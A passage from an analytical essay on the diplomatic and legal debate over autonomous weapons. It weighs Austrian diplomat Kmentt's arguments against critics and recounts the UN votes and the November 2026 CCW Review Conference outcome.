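Both sides claim to be protecting civilians. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja, in *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, complain that the expert group has given little attention to the possible benefits of autonomy. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and an army can risk losing it while waiting for a clearer view of a target. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

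The ICRC replies that makers of new weapons often promise greater precision, but that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it isn't a test of autonomous weapons, because commanders in those wars also chose to use a great deal of ordinary firepower. Austria accepts that AI could help protect civilians but doubts that software can judge, without human control, who is protected. Kmentt warns of "potentially flawed confidence in technological solutions", but he does not say what he would do if trials showed that an autonomous weapon harmed fewer civilians.

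Whether autonomous weapons would still be objectionable if they performed well probably depends on the objection. If the problem is error, good enough results should remove it. If killing by algorithm is wrong in itself, someone has to say how many additional civilian deaths would be acceptable to avoid it. Kmentt's texts do not address that trade-off.

### Policing and border control

In war, soldiers may shoot enemy soldiers simply because they belong to the other side. Police, however, may use force under human rights law only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, as the ICRC points out. An armed robot that fired at anyone crossing a border after dark would kill people whether or not they threatened anyone.

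Austria argues that an unpredictable system could use force arbitrarily and so violate the right to life. It also invokes the right to an effective remedy. If the border robot killed a migrant, the family could demand an investigation and redress but might be unable to establish who was responsible. Facial recognition would also raise privacy concerns.

Kmentt expects police and border forces to adopt autonomous weapons, though he gives no example of a force that has done so. His stronger point is that rules good enough for war may be inadequate elsewhere. Opponents of new rules could reply that human rights law already prohibits using such weapons at borders. Austria had no complete answer in 2025, when it asked other states which human rights concerns a treaty made under the CCW would leave open and where additional rules would be needed.

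The expert group was unlikely to resolve this. Reaching Critical Will noted that the chair's 2024 draft did not mention human rights law, and the September 2026 report does not mention it either. In his April 2026 speech, Kmentt said that no single forum could cover the whole subject and Austria was therefore also working in the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council.

### War, escalation and the spread of weapons

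Kmentt's security argument consists mostly of forecasts, for which he offers no data. He expects governments to use force more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. Zając replies, also without data, that governments that fear casualties have other reasons for restraint, and that those indifferent to casualties would behave as before. He adds that the amount of aggression matters more than the number of wars, and that autonomous weapons might help the victims of aggression.

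The escalation argument is also a prediction, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Suppose two navies station autonomous boats in disputed waters. One boat misreads a signal and fires, the other side's boats respond within seconds, and both navies have lost vessels before either government knows what happened. Austria observes that people look for ways out of a crisis, which machines may not do. It also warns that governments may struggle to establish who was behind an attack. Zając is most concerned that autonomous weapons might strike nuclear forces, deliberately or by accident. He thinks this danger justifies restricting particular types of autonomous weapon, but not banning them all. Austria's proposal has no specific rule on attacks against nuclear forces, although its limits on types of target could cover them.

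The evidence is better on proliferation. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that fighters had used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. These weapons still leave some decisions to people, but they share much of their technology with fully autonomous ones. Kmentt expects fully autonomous weapons to spread quickly because of their low prices, and thinks terrorists may come to favour them. Zając accepts that this would be disastrous but doubts that a treaty would help, because terrorists already ignore the law. He also sees no causal link between the sophisticated weapons governments build and the crude killing machines terrorists assemble.

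Austria replies in part that states should require safeguards during development, before others can acquire a weapon and modify it. The ICRC notes that armed groups have misused other weapons in this way. Such safeguards would do little against a group that builds its own drone from commercial parts. Austria asked in 2025 whether export controls would be effective, and Kmentt writes that controlling the spread of autonomous weapons will take political and technical measures as well as legal ones.

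The ICRC says an arms race is already under way. Kmentt most fears that it will become a "race to the bottom", in which rivals abandon legal and ethical limits to keep up with each other. That outcome is a prediction, although military investment in autonomy is already visible.

### The burden of proof

Both sides make many forecasts, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. An early post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva quoted the view that both camps have "more speculation than facts on their side". Zając places part of the burden on supporters of autonomous weapons, who must show in realistic and rigorous tests that each design can comply with the law of war. He suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail these tests.

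He rejects the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. His counterexample is an uncrewed fighter that attacks aircraft only inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Crews in modern air combat cannot realistically surrender except by bailing out, so every enemy aircraft in the zone is a lawful target. The example refutes the claim, but Kmentt doesn't make it. Under the two-tier approach, such a fighter could be legal as long as people kept it inside the zone.

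For ethical and security objections, Zając places the burden of proof on those who want a ban. Governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and he mentions Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea as countries that only military strength protects from conquest. Asking governments to give up a powerful weapon means asking them to accept danger, so the reasons must rest on values as widely shared as national defence, and on standards that critics would apply to every other weapon. He thinks the security objections are important enough but not yet proven, and that the dignity argument fails altogether.

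Zając assumes for the purpose of his article that autonomous weapons bring a significant military advantage. Kmentt disputes this for systems that escape human judgement and control, calling their advantage "unclear at best". If he is right, a government would lose little by banning those systems, so the case for a ban need not be overwhelming. His argument is much weaker for a reliable weapon that finds and kills enemy infantry. A country under invasion could lose a real advantage by giving up such a weapon, and Kmentt has not shown that dignity is a strong enough reason to ask it to do so.

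## The political argument: acting by 2026 without waiting for every power

According to Kmentt, some governments, mainly certain Western states, share his legal concerns but will accept rules only if every important military power does. He writes that the slow talks frustrate them too, but that they fear a treaty that the major powers would not join, that would conflict with their own military interests, and that their competitors would ignore. He calls this caution understandable on the surface but "probably shortsighted".

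### Should states wait for every military power?

Kmentt first doubts that uncontrollable weapons offer any military advantage. He adds that armed forces have had more than ten years to defend their interests in Geneva, so the rules under discussion already reflect them. His doubt about military advantage is persuasive for the prohibited weapons, because a commander who cannot predict where a drone will strike cannot rely on it to spare friendly troops. But the treaty would also regulate weapons that work well. If one army limits its drones to an hour's flight over ground its crews have just surveyed, while its enemy lets drones search for targets all day along the whole front, the first army will probably miss targets that the second would find. Anyone who believes that democracies must not lose an arms race will object mainly to these limits, and Kmentt's point about military value does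 not address that objection.

Kmentt also makes the legal argument that states that refuse rules until everyone joins are accepting, for themselves or their adversaries, weapons that they believe violate IHL. This is partly weak, because a government can stay out of a treaty and still decline to buy unlawful weapons, and a treaty will not disarm an adversary that refuses to join it. His stronger point is that states must uphold these principles whether or not others do. Much of the law of war already works this way. For example, an army may not shoot its prisoners even if its enemy does.

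The argument is harder to make if the treaty goes further than existing law. A law-abiding army loses nothing by joining a treaty that only spells out what IHL already requires, but opponents can ask what such a treaty adds. If the treaty sets stricter limits, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, the army gives up something its enemy keeps. Kmentt mostly assumes the first kind of treaty, although his ethical argument supports the second.

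Rules that bind only scrupulous states are a concrete worry for an exposed country such as Japan. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that every relevant state, including those with advanced technology, had to take part. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), defends that position. It points out that Russia, North Korea and Japan's ally the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in October 2026, and that China abstained. A protocol without these states would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

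Kmentt has no direct answer to this, and the precedents only partly support his case. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, so a ban can work without universal membership. But states adopted it by consensus, so no major power in the CCW blocked the text. The nuclear ban treaty is a closer parallel, and none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

His third point is that few international issues enjoy universal agreement, so insisting on it "effectively guarantees standstill". It also lets governments look committed to multilateralism while they blame others for the lack of results. The events of November 2026 support his claim about standstill. However, he treats two different conditions as one. A government may want every state to approve a treaty's text, or it may only want its main rivals to join before it does. The second condition gives no state a veto over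 negotiations, because a government could help a willing majority write a treaty and wait to ratify it.

Finally, Kmentt warns that delay will let the weapons spread until it is too late to stop them. This is plausible, since armies rarely give up equipment they have bought and trained with, but how much time is left is less clear. According to the Associated Press story *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (ABC News, 2026), the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use by August 2026. Three months later, the Swiss weekly WOZ reported in *Killerroboter* (2026) that combat drones were already diving at targets they had found themselves. The reported test near Bakhmut took place in 2024. Kmentt wanted rules before wide deployment, and that may still be possible, but states have probably missed the chance to agree on them before first use.

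Acting early also has a drawback, because diplomats may regulate technology that militaries have already moved beyond. The United States raised a version of this objection in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. The United States preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it without waiting for ratifications and revise it as technology and military practice changed.

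A protocol can take years to enter into force, which is a problem for Kmentt because he argues that action is urgent. But the American timetable weakens this objection. The United States proposed a first version of the guidelines by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031, so its plan would also be slow. Guidelines also do little to solve the problem of trust, because a government that expects its rivals to break a treaty has no better reason to expect them to follow voluntary rules.

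The complaint that campaigners count only a treaty as success has more merit. Reto Wollenmann, the Swiss foreign ministry's senior adviser on AI and international security, told WOZ that the talks were among the last on IHL in which the United States, China and Russia still cooperated, and that this had great value in itself. Kmentt gives such cooperation little weight. In early 2025 he wrote that a decade of discussion had produced little "in terms of concrete outcomes". In September 2026 states accepted a shared definition and a statement that machines cannot bear responsibility, and both are worth something even if no treaty follows. But neither stops anyone from using an uncontrollable weapon, which is what Kmentt wants rules to do.

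### His criticism of the consensus rule

Kmentt accuses Russia of using procedure to delay discussion and of rejecting any expression of urgency in the experts' reports. He also thinks the consensus rule keeps the agenda narrow, because "certain actors" have opposed requests to look beyond international humanitarian law.

Another weakness is that roughly a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW. Kmentt told the ASEAN forum that non-membership was particularly common in its region. Many Global South countries that could take part do not. He also complains that the expert group gets little public attention and that few people scrutinise the states that block progress.

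Yet Kmentt describes procedural barriers as "in the end, excuses for political choices". If he is right, a different voting rule would let other states go ahead without Russia and the United States but would not change what either of them wants. In early 2025 he wanted the CCW's expert group to recommend negotiations on a binding treaty. He did not propose leaving the CCW, but he wanted supporters to build political pressure elsewhere at the same time, above all in the General Assembly.

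### The General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly includes every UN member and can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, but it can start negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. Kmentt says Austria's initiatives there "democratize" the debate by bringing in states that are outside the CCW or cannot afford to follow the talks in Geneva.

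The UN General Assembly's work on autonomous weapons built on a joint statement by 70 states in 2022. Austria and a changing group of partners have raised the subject every year since. A draft resolution goes to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states, and then to the plenary. The two votes can differ because delegations may be absent or change their position.

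- **2023:** States stressed the urgent need to address the weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. This was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. It won 164 votes in committee, and the plenary adopted it on 22 December.
- **2024:** States called for informal consultations, which took place in New York in 2025. The plenary adopted the resolution on 2 December with 166 votes in favour.
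- **2025:** States reaffirmed the earlier points and called on the expert group to complete its set of elements before its mandate ended.
- **2026:** States called on CCW members to move to negotiations on an instrument. The committee approved the draft on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

In his article, Kmentt gives the figures of 164 and 166 one after the other without saying that they come from different stages. Because they do, they cannot show that support grew. The committee votes of 2023 and 2026 are comparable and almost identical. That is still a good result for Austria, because governments were voting for negotiations in 2026, a bigger step than the report they voted for in 2023.

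However, the votes overstate support for a treaty. An "instrument" can be non-binding, so a government could vote yes in 2026 without wanting a protocol. Far fewer states also sponsored the 2025 draft than supported it. When the United Nations circulated it that October, it had 21 sponsors. They came from every region and included Brazil, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, but Belgium was the only NATO member and none were permanent members of the Security Council.

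Kmentt thinks the resolutions let the expert group's chair hear a wider range of views, through the New York consultations, and let the Assembly set clear expectations for the group. But the resolutions could not remove a veto in Geneva. Three weeks after the October vote, two of the five states that had opposed the resolution shaped the outcome of the Review Conference.

### How the 2026 deadline slipped

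At the start of 2025, Kmentt wanted the expert group to finish by the end of that year, even though its mandate ran into 2026. This would have left time to negotiate before the date set in the 2023 joint call. The group missed that target, and in April 2026 he told the ASEAN forum that it was "close to the finishing line". He hoped that its text would become the basis for negotiations and that a "strong and united call" would carry states into the next phase. He was right that a text was near. The group adopted its report in September, although with the late cuts described earlier. But he underestimated how firmly the few remaining opponents would resist negotiations.

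Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August. They said their concerns had not changed but "the risks have intensified", because weapons technology was developing at record speed and regulation was falling further behind. They added that when the engineers who build these systems ask for limits, "states cannot afford to remain passive". The Associated Press noted that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

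In 2023 they had asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026, but by August the most anyone could hope for was a decision to begin them. They called the November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules. In doing so, they backed the forum whose rules Kmentt had criticised and left themselves no obvious alternative if one state objected.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

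The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival plans, which 日本時事新聞 compiled from the official papers.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
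| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Austria and its six partners argued that states should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Only about a dozen states supported their one-year deadline, according to Løvold, while a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028. At mid-week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

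Russia disrupted the meeting on its first day by demanding a change to the rules of procedure that would stop observers such as the European Union from speaking, WOZ reported. From Tuesday, delegates therefore discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. At a reception on the first evening, Wollenmann showed a Peruvian colleague a compromise under which states would open the way to negotiations and decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. The Peruvian nodded, and Wollenmann then approached the American and Russian delegates.

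Løvold, who supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Because the sessions were closed, parts of it rest on what delegates told each other in the corridors. By Thursday evening the main parts of the protocol proposal were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". A new draft on Friday referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight the majority gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

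At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft on the screen was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer promised a treaty. Russia still objected, reportedly to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb to the French news agency AFP without naming the countries that had asked for it.

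### What states agreed

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group is to draw up an instrument "by consensus" over two years, without prejudging its nature. The group must specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them, and consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, it is to recommend a legal form, including whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, according to 日本時事新聞.

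This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group only collected elements for an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler reproduces. The deadline matches the proposal for a protocol by 2028, and the ten days a year match the American plan. The difference between "elaborate" and "negotiate" may also matter little in practice, because delegates who draft a text by consensus will bargain over it either way.

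The absence of any commitment to a treaty matters more. Both the group's recommendation in 2028 and any protocol that follows would need consensus. The protocol's content is uncertain too. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL allows states to forbid and which they can regulate. That resembles the two-tier approach, but states had removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" a few hours earlier. The ICRC had also told the conference in a working paper that the experts' final text lacked a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for one. If so, the ban in the July draft did not survive the September cuts after all, and its supporters must persuade the same governments to restore it.

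The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate and called the outcome a missed opportunity. It took some comfort that an overwhelming majority had spoken in favour of negotiations. Løvold concludes that states serious about preventing harm will now have to look outside the CCW.

### Austria after the conference

The Austrian foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem. She added that Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating mandate and would keep working to regulate these weapons, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026).

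On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament backed her unanimously. According to a parliamentary press release, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), the committee passed a resolution asking the government to keep pressing for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over critical functions, especially target selection and the use of force. The committee also asked for international rules on all other autonomous weapons and a common EU position. The wording is looser than that of Austria's submission to the UN and could be read as requiring a person to choose each target, which would ban every autonomous weapon.

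The Greens wanted to go further and proposed an Austrian law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and select human targets. Their deputy David Stögmüller argued that Austria needed such a law to be credible abroad. Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party said that the coalition agreed with the Greens on almost everything but had reservations about Austria acting alone.

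Her hesitation resembles the one Kmentt criticises in other Western governments. If uncontrollable weapons offer no clear military advantage, and a state should uphold its principles whatever others do, Austria would lose little by banning them at home first. The cases differ, though, because Kmentt asks states to act together even if some powers stay out, and a treaty with a hundred members would put far more pressure on outsiders than one country's law.

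Austria faces a similar choice abroad. Kmentt's warnings about standstill and delay support seeking negotiations outside the CCW. But the protocol that Austria and its six partners proposed in November would have needed consensus. If Austria stays with the expert group until 2028, it keeps the major powers in the talks but accepts their veto. It could instead ask the General Assembly, where a majority would suffice, to open negotiations, but several of the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away.
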